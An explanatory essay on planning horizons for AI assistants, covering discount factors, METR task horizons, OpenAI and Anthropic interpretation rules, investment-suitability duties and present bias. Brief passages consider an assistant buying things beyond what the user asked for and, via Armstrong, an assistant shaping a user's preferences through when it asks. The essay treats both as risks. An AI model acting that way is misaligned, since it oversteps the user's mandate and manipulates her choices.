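# Whose time horizon an AI assistant should plan over when serving a user

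## Planning horizons and the three candidates

An AI assistant is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out requests for a person. It answers questions, books flights, drafts letters and increasingly spends money. Any assistant that plans has to settle on a *planning horizon*, which is how far into the future it counts the consequences of what it does now. It may foresee consequences beyond the horizon, but they don't affect its choice.

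An assistant acts for someone else, so it could plan over any of three horizons. The *stated horizon* is the period the user names or plainly implies. The *reflective horizon* is the period she would choose after informed and careful thought. The *assistant's own horizon* is the period it plans over by default because of its training and design. Planning over different horizons can lead to different actions even when everyone agrees on the facts, and the question is which horizon the assistant should use. The mathematics comes from economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns to collect reward by trial and error). The argument about whose judgement should count comes mostly from ethics and from research on aligning AI systems with the people who use them.

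### A year of travel, or a course

Suppose a user gives an assistant $12,000 and asks it to plan a year of travel. If the assistant held back $3,000, she could take a course that would add $1,200 a year to her income for the following five years. For simplicity, we assume that a dollar of travel is worth a dollar of income and that the extra income is certain. We also leave aside for now whether she has authorised the assistant to buy anything except travel.

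The crudest way to set a horizon is a hard cut-off after T periods. The planner adds up the value in the first T periods, including the present one, and gives everything later a weight of zero. With T = 1 the assistant counts only this year, in which the course costs $3,000 and returns nothing, so it spends all $12,000 on travel. The course returns $1,200 with T = 2 and $2,400 with T = 3, which is still less than its price. With T = 4 the assistant counts three later years, in which the course returns $3,600, so it buys the course. Over all five later years the course returns $6,000, twice its price.

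Planners that stop at a fixed horizon often estimate the value of the state they have reached by then. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the example of chess programs, which search a limited number of moves ahead and then roughly evaluate the resulting position. Similarly, an assistant that counts only this year could record "has completed the course" as an asset worth $4,000 in December, and it would then buy the course. But that $4,000 summarizes the value of the course in later years, so an assistant that uses it is planning beyond December, even if its nominal horizon ends there.

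A cut-off also puts a great deal of weight on one boundary. In the example the whole decision turns on whether the third later year falls inside it. The usual alternative is exponential discounting, which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) traces to a model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. The planner picks a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies value by γ for each period of delay. If r₀ is what happens now, r₁ what happens one period from now, and so on, the plan is worth

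V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A γ near 0 makes the planner short-sighted, and a γ near 1 makes it weigh distant years almost like this one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below 1 also has the technical advantage of keeping the sum finite even when a task never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. Since each further period of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, the ranking of two options never reverses merely because their dates draw nearer. Present bias, the extra weight on the present that makes people abandon a plan when the moment to act arrives, departs from this pattern.

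If all five later years count, the course is worth buying when 1,200 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) exceeds 3,000. The sum in brackets must therefore exceed 2.5, which requires γ to be above about 0.78.

| Annual γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Discounted value of the extra income | What the assistant buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 years | $1,163 | travel only |
| 0.75 | 4 years | $2,746 | travel only |
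| 0.78 | 4.5 years | $3,026 | the course, narrowly |
| 0.90 | 10 years | $4,423 | the course |
| 1.00 | no limit | $6,000 | the course |

Only a number inside the planner changes from row to row. The user has the same money and prospects throughout.

### Reading a discount factor as a length of time

The second column of the table uses a rule of thumb: a discount factor of γ gives an *effective horizon* of about 1/(1−γ) periods. This is the sum of the weights on all periods, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it equals the number of fully weighted periods that would have the same total weight. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses the rule to choose discount factors for its experiments, with 0.5 giving two steps, 0.75 four and 0.875 eight.

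The rule matches the hard cut-off exactly when a steady benefit never ends. If the extra $1,200 went on forever, the choice would flip at γ = 0.714, an effective horizon of 3.5 years, which is this year plus the two and a half years it then takes to earn back $3,000. In the example the benefit stops after five years, so the weight that γ puts on later years adds nothing, and the planner needs the higher factor of 0.78 to reach the same decision.

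Years beyond the horizon this rule gives still carry some weight, though. Hutter prefers to set the horizon at the point where half the total weight is used up, which comes after ln 2 / ln(1/γ) periods, or a little under three years at γ = 0.78. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the time needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. To cover all but 5%, the same γ gives about twelve years. So an assistant can be described as looking four or five years ahead and still give some weight to what happens in ten years. The difference hardly matters for a modest benefit such as the course, but it would matter for a small chance of a very large loss in year ten.

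A longer horizon also doesn't always favour the option that looks patient, because it gives more weight to later losses as well as later gains. Samiei and colleagues give a toy problem in which a planner can take 10 points at once, or take a path that yields nothing, then 50, then minus 50. A planner with a low γ takes the 10 because the 50 is too far off. With a γ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72, it chooses the path to the 50. With a higher γ it takes the 10 again, because the loss that follows the 50 counts almost as much as the gain.

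γ is also ambiguous because it can reflect different reasons for discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare discounting across biology, economics and machine learning and find three broad origins: impatience, the risk of never collecting the later reward, and a change in the standard by which people measure rewards, such as inflation. The second is a fact about the world. If the user had a 22% chance each year of leaving the occupation in which the course pays off, a perfectly patient planner would weight the later income as if γ were 0.78. An assistant that lowers its estimate of the income to allow for that risk, and then also discounts for it, counts the risk twice.

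Tannira and Bettencourt also show that an observer can't tell slower growth in a reward from steeper discounting. If the user declines the course, she may be counting only this year. Or she may be counting all five later years and expecting the course to bring in $500 a year, in which case it returns $2,500 and she is right to refuse. Her refusal alone does not reveal her horizon. The example therefore holds the facts fixed, because better evidence can help resolve a disagreement about what the course will earn but not one about how many years to count.

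### Four lengths of time

The planning horizon is easy to confuse with how long an assistant stays in service, how long its mandate lasts, and the length of the longest task it can complete.

An assistant stays in service until somebody switches it off or replaces it. Hutter notes that people often cannot say in advance how long they will let a system run, because that depends on how well it performs. An assistant's planning horizon can be shorter or longer than its service, as two designs by the engineer Koen Holtman show. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that acts for an unlimited number of steps but plans only N steps ahead each time it chooses. It never starts on an investment that pays off after more than N steps, however long it runs. The course is such an investment, so an assistant that looked one year ahead would pass it over this January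 and every January after. This is one reason why repeated short-range planning over a long service needs separate treatment. Holtman's other agent stops automatically after a set number of steps, but it plans with a model of the world that has no automatic stop, so it plans for a future well past its own shutdown.

A *mandate* is what a user has authorised an assistant to do, with which resources and for how long. In the example, it covers $12,000 and one year. The mandate limits when the assistant may act but does little to determine which consequences it should weigh. A gardener hired for one summer may reasonably ask how tall a tree will be in twenty years before planting it beside the house. Weighing later consequences doesn't expand the assistant's authority, either. It could count all five later years, conclude that the course is the better use of the money, and tell the user so, but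 it couldn't buy the course on its own authority because she asked for travel.

The last of the four causes the most confusion, because researchers call it a "time horizon". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the phrase for the length of task a model can complete. METR records how long human experts take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend in time horizons to estimate when it would reach tasks of a working month or a working year, and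 also warns that the figure does not describe how long a model can work unattended.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November 2026 update that the best models complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

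The length of the tasks a model can complete does not determine how far ahead it considers consequences for a user. A pension calculator runs for a few seconds but projects forty years ahead. A model that could do a week of expert work on a user's itinerary, comparing every fare and visa rule, might give no weight to how the trip would affect the user the following January. The choice of horizon still matters more for a more capable model, because a model that can carry out long projects can act on distant aims that a weaker one could only mention.

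Even a single task's length can be measured in more than one way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes, since repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into eighty. Neither number determines how much a run changes or how long the effects last. One of the paper's cases ran for 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them changed anything outside the program, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A single purchase can affect someone for years.

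### Whose horizon

In the example, the user asks the assistant to plan a year of travel, so the natural reading is that her stated horizon is one year. The best short reason for using it is that the money and the life are hers. It is also the only one of the three horizons she has communicated, so she can check the assistant's work against it. An assistant that spends the $12,000 on travel has done what she asked.

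The case for the reflective horizon starts from the fact that people make requests quickly and live with the results for longer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), drawing on psychology and behavioural economics, reports that people's judgements in the moment differ systematically from those they make after reflecting, getting new information or experiencing the outcome. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes someone learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. Each answer satisfies the request, but together they may keep the person from learning the subject. The traveller may not have thought of the course. If she would choose it after seeing the figures, an assistant that plans over only one year follows the wording of her request but neglects something she cares about more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)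 treats the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in assistant design, and holds that assistants must support users while respecting what they say they want.

Appealing to reflection still requires someone to choose a horizon. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes reflective endorsement as a test of whether an AI system has served someone well, concedes that the test depends on when the person looks back. The traveller may regret the course if she is asked this December, after a shorter trip and before any extra income, but she may be glad of it if she is asked in five years.

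The assistant's own horizon has the weakest claim to authority, because it is not the horizon of anyone whose life is at stake. The best argument for it is that an assistant needs some default, since many requests name no period and it cannot take its user through careful reflection before every purchase. Developers can at least examine a default before they release it, though they may find problems. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience. In experiments by Samiei and colleagues, a program gathering scattered rewards on a grid did best with an effective horizon of 16 or 32 steps, while one that had to reach a distant prize before it vanished did best with 128 and nearly as well with 32. A default of 32 would have served both tasks fairly well, but a default of 16 would have done much worse on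 the second. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that language models discount the future less steeply than people do, but unstably from one context to the next.

The default matters even for an assistant that intends to defer to its user. If it looks for consequences only through December, it will not find the extra income, so it will have no reason to ask her whether she wants those later years counted.

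## The horizon a user states

A stated horizon can set a deadline for results, the period over which benefits count, or how long the assistant may keep acting. People often name no period, and when they do name one, they usually don't say which of these they mean. An assistant meant to follow its user's horizon therefore has to interpret the request first.

### What "plan my year" leaves open

Suppose the traveller writes only "plan my year" and gives the assistant the same $12,000. If the year is a deadline, she has to be home by 31 December, and the assistant should reject any trip that runs into January. She may still care about what happens after December. For example, a two-year rail card that costs $500 and saves her $350 a year loses her $150 if the assistant counts only this year's savings, but gains her $200 if it counts next year's too. She would have the card long before the deadline,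 so the deadline doesn't determine whether she should buy it. The course raises the same problem, since she could finish it by December but the extra income would come later.

The year might also limit how long the assistant may act. Say a landlord abroad holds a $400 deposit and returns it only to tenants who send a claim in January. An assistant that must stop acting on 31 December can't send that claim, even if its plan counted on getting the $400 back. It would have to choose another flat or leave her a reminder to send the claim herself.

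Rios-Sialer and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating the moment at which a planner assesses outcomes from the interval over which it weighs them. They treat the first as a constraint, so choosing an action that cannot take effect by the deadline is incoherent, however large its benefit. The interval, or benefit period, only affects how much an option is worth, so an option that produces some of its benefit within the period still gets partial credit.

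The preposition often shows which meaning applies. "By December" usually sets a deadline, "for the next five years" sets a benefit period, and "until June" limits how long the assistant should keep going. "Plan my year" has no preposition, and it also leaves unclear whether the year starts today or in January.

### Asking, inferring and assuming

The assistant can fill such a gap by asking. Whether to interrupt the user depends on how likely her answer is to change the plan and how much the change would matter. In the example, the course leaves the user $3,000 better off if she counts all five later years, and the assistant can't buy it without her approval. If p is the probability that she would want those years counted, asking is worth about p × $3,000 to her, minus the trouble of answering. Even at p = 0.05, that is $150 for perhaps a minute of her time. For a sturdier suitcase that would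 save her $20 in later years, the same probability gives $1, so the assistant should pick a suitcase without asking.

The assistant can also tell the user how long the course would take to earn back its price, and ask whether she wants it. Few people could say how many years ahead they consider, and the assistant doesn't need to know.

Assistants have not been good at asking questions. In *Conversational Planning for Personal Plans*, Christakopoulou, Qu and colleagues (2025) observed that a person asked to help with a holiday or a fitness goal would start with a few questions, whereas popular chatbots answered with long bulleted lists. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a planner that chooses at each turn whether to ask a question, add a step or change one. In both published demonstrations, the planner still began by adding three steps, with follow-up questions attached. This order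 may be sensible because a rough plan gives the user something to correct. But the evaluation consists of worked examples, so it can't show how often the planner asks the question that matters.

For *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) watched 14 people aged from 20 to over 80 plan long-term tasks with ChatGPT, then interviewed them. The tasks included losing weight, a 14-day trip to Japan and learning about microfinance. Participants valued the way ChatGPT broke a large goal into steps, but many found the plans generic. One complained that it never asked how many people were travelling, which would have changed the whole plan. Another, whose flight landed at 10 p.m., got an itinerary that assumed a daytime arrival. Wang and Liu had switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so it knew less about these people than it might have known about a regular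 user. That gave it more reason to ask questions, but it asked the participant planning the Japan trip questions only after being told to.

The study is more useful for inferring the horizon, because it suggests that an assistant can do this partly from the kind of task. For trips and parties, which have an end date and many interdependent parts, participants wanted precise plans in advance. For health and relationships, which recur every week, they wanted general guidance that could change, and one said that too much detail made her anxious. For learning and career goals with no clear end, they wanted a rough map. An assistant could reasonably infer from "plan my trip to Japan" that the horizon ends soon after the flight home, and from "help me get fit" that it has no end. "Plan my year" is harder because a year of travel has an end date but can also be a step in a career. The study had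 14 participants and didn't observe whether anyone carried out a plan, so these patterns suggest what people want but aren't evidence of what works for them.

When the assistant neither asks nor finds a clue about the user's time horizon, it uses a default. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects a model to fill in the details of an underspecified instruction itself while carefully controlling side effects. A default causes the least trouble when the assistant states it. The assistant can say in one line, "I have planned for this year only and left out anything that pays off later," so that the user can object before spending any money.

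### How developers tell assistants to read requests

Two developers have published detailed rules for interpreting user requests. The rules cover requests in general, so applying them to time horizons requires some extrapolation.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata. Immediate desires are what the user wants from this exchange, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content. Final goals are the motives behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point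 out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. Background desiderata are standards the user would never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.

The traveller's immediate desire is a year's itinerary. Her final goal might be a last adventure before settling down, or a break that leaves her better placed for work, and the course serves only the second. As with the extra bugs, Claude should mention the course and leave the decision to her. Her background desiderata may matter most, because they can extend the plan beyond the year she named. She presumably doesn't want to return in January without enough money for rent, even though she didn't mention January. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Their separate passage on users' long-term wellbeing could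 support planning even further ahead.

In its section on the letter and spirit of instructions, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should consider the intent and context behind the wording and how to help users reach their long-term goals. The model must never pursue goals on its own that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but may not message the colleague itself. If the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that holds up under several readings, or make a safe guess and state its assumptions, and ask questions where they help. When it takes actions, it should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. To avoid trivial questions, it should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person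 would want.

One of OpenAI's examples shows that an assistant can easily distinguish the different kinds of horizon. A user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the assistant to book everything. In the recommended reply, the assistant repeats the dates, proposes a $4,000 budget, says it will finish the reservations within 24 hours, and asks for corrections. The user gave only the trip dates, and the assistant added a limit on its own working time, which she can change before it books anything. It does not mention a benefit period, an omission that hardly matters for three days of meetings but would matter for a year of travel.

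These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026, but the changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenage users, false premises and statements about a model's abilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that an assistant should look beyond the request when it interprets and advises, but stay within the request when it acts. OpenAI's version is stricter because neither users nor developers can override its ban on pursuing unstated goals. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, so a traveller who wanted to know in advance how her assistant would treat the course would probably learn more from OpenAI's rule.

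### The duty to ask in investment advice

Financial regulators addressed a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, requires them under Rule 2111 to have a reasonable basis for believing a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must make a diligent effort to learn the customer's investment profile, which includes age, finances, risk tolerance, liquidity needs and "investment time horizon". FINRA's guidance explains the horizon as the months, years or decades the customer expects to invest to reach a particular goal. Since 2020, a separate federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, has covered recommendations to retail customers, and it also includes the time horizon in the customer's profile.

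The European Union's MiFID II, a directive on financial markets, works in much the same way. Its detailed rules require a firm that gives advice to find out, where relevant, how long the client wishes to hold the investment. A firm that cannot obtain the information it needs to judge suitability may not make a recommendation.

An assistant could use much of this approach. Each goal has its own horizon, so the same client can have a three-year horizon for a house deposit and a thirty-year one for a pension. FINRA also lists liquidity needs separately, because someone investing for thirty years may still need cash soon. Similarly, the traveller could count all five later years and still be unable to spare $3,000 before her deposits come back.

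The duty also depends on who proposed the transaction. Rule 2111 applies to recommendations, and MiFID II lets a firm carry out a client's own order for a simple product without assessing whether it suits the client. A request for a return flight to Lisbon on 3 May resembles an order, so the assistant can book it without asking about the user's next five years. "Plan my year" is closer to a request for advice, because the assistant will choose most of the purchases.

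The European ban on recommending without the facts suits investment because mistakes there are expensive and can take years to show. The same is true of some requests that people now bring to assistants, such as whether to leave a job or which degree to take. For those, an assistant that doesn't know the user's time horizon should find out before recommending anything. The ban would be too strict for most of what assistants do, since users don't want to state a time horizon before getting, for example, a restaurant suggestion.

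### Whether models keep to a horizon they are given

A model needs to act on a user's horizon as well as read it correctly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. They gave each of 30 models 960 versions of the question, varying the deadline, the size of the later payment, the framing, the labels and the order of the options. The deadlines of one, two and five years are the informative ones, because only the six-month payment arrives in time and a model that respects the deadline must choose it. The table gives the share of answers in which models chose the ten-year payment.

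| Deadline in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| none | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, chose a payment that would arrive after the deadline. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer in at least 94% of cases, because it mostly picked whichever was listed first. The older Qwen3-4B did worse, and became more likely to choose the late payment as the deadline moved from one year to five, as if a longer deadline were a general reason to prefer later payments. Most of the other small open models also failed. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4,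 GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 all chose the payment that met the deadline in 95–100% of cases.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models were reasoning about the deadline. They think the models apply a fixed cut-off, taking the early payment whenever the deadline is under ten years, and they point out that two smaller Claude models start choosing by the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But at those deadlines both payments arrive in time, so the deadline doesn't rule out either one. The test also kept the payment dates fixed, so a model that correctly checked whether the money would arrive in time would also switch at exactly ten years. Moving the later payment to seven years and setting a deadline of eight would distinguish the two explanations.

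Most models also did better when the prompt described a committee's decision or stressed trade-offs, and worse when it described a personal choice, which is the usual situation for an assistant. The test format was limited at deadlines of one and three months, because neither payment would arrive in time and the models still had to pick one, whereas a good assistant would tell the user that neither option works.

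The last row of the table shows what happens when the user states no horizon. All four models then chose to wait ten years in most cases. That choice is defensible, since waiting earns between about 18% and 40% a year, but it would be bad advice for someone who needs a house deposit next spring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no steady default. It chose the later payment 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first. A user who leaves out her horizon may therefore get a long one, or one that depends on the order in which she typed her options.

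A vaguer instruction produced weaker results in older models. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models from six companies to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Each model then considered a list of eight choices between a sooner and a later payment of about 20 cents and reported where it would first switch to the later one. The switching point implies a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instruction could shift it by 0.33 at most. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and others answered almost at random.

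The two responsive models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster, but no model adjusted to the country it was told the person lived in. When told to act as an AI assistant, both tended to favour the future. Mazyaki and colleagues attribute the two models' success to their training in step-by-step reasoning. This is plausible, but two models are weak evidence for it.

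Their measure also gives the highest score to the largest possible swing, and it isn't clear that a good assistant should swing that far. "Be future-oriented" names no period, so unlike a two-year deadline, it has no correct answer. The models are also dated, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Together, the two studies suggest that a user who wants a capable model to respect her horizon should give it a date. Neither study tested a model on a long plan, where it would have to keep to that date over dozens of separate choices.

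### When the stated horizon should decide

The main argument for deferring to the stated horizon is that the user has authority over her own life. How much enjoyment to give up this year for income in later years depends on what she values, and better forecasts give an assistant no special insight into that. Askell and colleagues similarly ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within her own purview. But the argument applies only to what she has actually decided. When she wrote "a year", she was choosing how long to travel. She may not have considered over what period to count the benefits, so an assistant should not treat the phrase as a considered refusal to look past December.

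Deferring to the horizon a user states also makes the assistant predictable, since two assistants with different defaults should give her broadly similar plans if both keep to the period she named. This is a good reason to follow even a horizon she picked somewhat arbitrarily.

A short horizon can limit side effects, but it can also cause them if the assistant ignores later consequences. An assistant that works only on this year's travel has little reason to open accounts or sign contracts that outlast the trip, and a date on which it must stop acting limits the damage from a misunderstanding. Suppose, however, that a hotel offers a $900 stay with nothing to pay until February. A planner that gives no weight to anything after December would treat the room as free. So the assistant can use the stated year to limit which benefits it pursues and how long it acts, but it should still count the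 bills that its own choices will leave the user.

Deferring to the user's stated horizon fails most clearly when the user hasn't stated one, because the assistant then has to rely on its own inference or default. Users often leave the horizon out, and the form of a request can encourage this. The opening template that Wang and Liu offered their participants had slots for the person's situation and the topic, but none for a time period.

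Stating a horizon in haste is a milder problem. Of the 89 prompts in Wang and Liu's study, 11 started a plan, while 33 asked for more detail or for changes. The templates prompted some of those revisions, but participants who wrote their own prompts also kept adding constraints as they saw what was missing. Because a first request is often a draft, an assistant can treat its horizon as provisional while the plan is easy to change, and confirm it before paying for anything non-refundable.

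A stated horizon is hardest to handle when the user chose it without knowing about a later cost. Suppose the traveller can renew a professional licence for $150 in October, or let it lapse and pay $800 to reinstate it in January. Over one year the renewal only loses her money, so an assistant that followed her horizon strictly would let the licence lapse without telling her. Almost anyone would want to be told. Yet nearly every choice has some later downside, and an assistant that raised them all would in effect ignore her stated horizon. OpenAI notes a related danger, that people who have to confirm too many trivial steps start approving everything automatically. The value of asking gives a rough threshold here too. The licence is worth raising because doing so takes one sentence and could save her $650. If she then lets it lapse anyway, the assistant has more reason to follow her one-year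 horizon, because she has now chosen it knowing about the $800 fee.

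## When a user's wishes at different times conflict

A user can say how far ahead she wants an assistant to plan, know every relevant downside, and still give it different instructions in different months. Sometimes she has learned something in the meantime, but people also reverse their plans when nothing has changed except how soon they have to act. The assistant then has two sincere but conflicting instructions from the same person and needs a reason to follow one over the other.

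### How present bias reverses a choice

Economists usually model present bias by adding one number to exponential discounting. The planner keeps its discount factor, here written δ, and also multiplies everything that doesn't happen now by β, which lies between 0 and 1:

V = r₀ + β(δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …)

When β is 1, the model is ordinary exponential discounting. A lower β reduces the weight on every later period by the same extra proportion, so it changes how the planner compares the present with the future but not how the planner compares two future dates. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) credits David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin with popularising the model in the late 1990s.

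Suppose the traveller has β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, and has to choose this January between the course and $3,000 of extra travel. The travel would happen now, so she counts it in full. The extra income is worth 1,200 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵), or about $5,158, before she applies β, and about $2,579 afterwards. That is less than $3,000, so she chooses the travel.

If the assistant had asked her the same question a year earlier, both the travel and the income would have been in the future. β would have halved both, and the extra year of delay would have taken a further 5% off each, leaving her to compare about $1,425 of travel with about $2,450 of income. Both amounts are reduced by the same factor, so this is equivalent to comparing $3,000 with $5,158, and she would have picked the course.

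The user therefore told the assistant "keep $3,000 for the course" last January and tells it "spend it all on travel" this January, although her β and δ never changed. If the course runs every year and always pays off over the following five, she has a third option, which is to take it next January. Taking it now looks $421 worse to her than travelling, while taking it next year looks $1,025 better than never taking it. If the assistant agreed to wait, she would ask to wait again every January, and it would never book the course. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) studies a simpler model with β alone, which produces both this kind of procrastination and plans that people abandon halfway.

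Present bias differs from a short horizon. A user who discounted exponentially with γ = 0.7 would also decline the course today, but she would have declined it a year ago too, so the assistant would get the same instruction both times. The present-biased traveller weighs later years against each other with δ = 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 years, yet still turns down an investment that earns back its price in the third year.

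### Choosing a standard of welfare

The assistant needs a standard of welfare to say that one of the two instructions is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel report that economists who use the β–δ model tend to rely on one of two standards. Under the *long-run criterion*, her life is evaluated using δ alone, without β, so her long-run preference is treated as the true one. By this standard, travelling costs her $2,158, the gap between $5,158 and $3,000. The criterion is convenient for an assistant, which could plan with the same discount factor whenever she asked.

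One argument for it is that she would choose the course one, two or ten years ahead, and disagrees only on the day itself. But ten earlier answers are hardly better evidence than one, because in each of those decisions she gives up nothing on the day she decides, so β cancels out. Bernheim and Rangel set out, without endorsing, the opposing view that people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Someone who has just landed in Lisbon may know better than she did at her desk what another month there is worth. Her choices alone can't settle which view is right.

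The other common standard treats her at each date as a separate person. A change counts as an improvement only if it makes at least one of these people better off and none worse off. The traveller of last January and the traveller of this January disagree about the course, so neither option is an improvement on the other.

Bernheim and Rangel propose a standard that does not divide the user into separate selves. It counts one option as better than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The date of the decision is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that can affect her choice but that someone choosing for her should not treat as part of the options. When such conditions change which of two options she chooses, the standard leaves the two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the standard never ranks options in a circle, and that no other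 standard consistent with all her choices can rank more options.

This settles many cases. If the course cost less than $2,579, she would buy it whether the assistant asked her today or a year ahead, and if it cost more than $5,158, she would refuse both times. Her choices conflict only between those prices, and with a β of 0.9 that range would shrink to between $4,642 and $5,158. But the $3,000 course falls inside the wider range, where the assistant most needs guidance.

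An analyst may also discard some choices if she gives a good reason, such as that the situation confused or manipulated the person. If the assistant had shown the traveller a page of beach photographs just before asking, it would have grounds to set that answer aside. But discarding every choice the traveller makes on the day would in effect bring back the long-run criterion. The assistant would need evidence that having the trip within reach confuses her, not just that it changes her answer.

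Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a more radical objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They doubt that there is a true preference to find. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. This method assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has given a psychological explanation of how such an agent would reason.

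In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone chooses is no reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices seem inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the right choice.

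Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and "SuperReasoner", who is Joe with perfect information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each option would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But the researchers know of no rule of reasoning that would require him to rank the options based on those facts, so he too might take whichever is more prominent without making a mistake.

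On this view, the traveller may have no hidden answer about the course. She can't work out from the figures how much a month in Lisbon should count against a higher income in three years. The argument has limits, some of which Infante and colleagues acknowledge. A customer who picks the more expensive of two energy tariffs for the same power has made a mistake, and an assistant could tell a traveller that paying extra for an identical seat is a mistake too. The argument also shows only that a consistent preference need not exist, and people may well have one about things they have considered for years.

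Their more modest alternative is to "regularise" a person's choices. A professional who acts for a client may have to smooth out conflicting choices to get a model she can use, but she shouldn't claim that the client held the smoothed preferences all along. An assistant could likewise plan with δ = 0.95 as a working assumption, and treat the traveller's refusal this January as a reason to revise it. An assistant that took 0.95 to be what she truly wants would see the same refusal as a lapse. Using it as a working assumption seems safer, because an assistant rarely knows enough about its user to be confident of what she truly wants.

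### Who chooses when to ask

The assistant could instead ask the user which of her preferences she wants to prevail. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Humans are not agents* why this may not work. He imagines someone who doesn't want to live past a hundred but every year will want to live to the next. The yearly wishes add up to living forever, which contradicts the long-term wish, so the two aren't the preferences of one consistent agent.

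Suppose a person has no settled view about whether his long-term or short-term preferences should win. His scheduler must send him first to a philosopher who favours one or the other, and he will permanently adopt the advice of the first one he meets. The scheduler wants to satisfy his preferences but, by choosing the first meeting, also decides what they will be. Armstrong points out that an AI system that learns someone's preferences while helping them would have many chances to shape those preferences in this way.

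An assistant with a long horizon of its own could ask the traveller about the course a year ahead and enrol her as soon as she agreed. One with a short horizon could wait until January. Each could truthfully report that it had asked her. If the assistant waits until the last moment, the traveller decides when β counts against the course, so waiting isn't neutral. The assistant can at least choose when to ask for reasons unrelated to her likely answer, such as the enrolment deadline, and remind her in January of what she said the year before.

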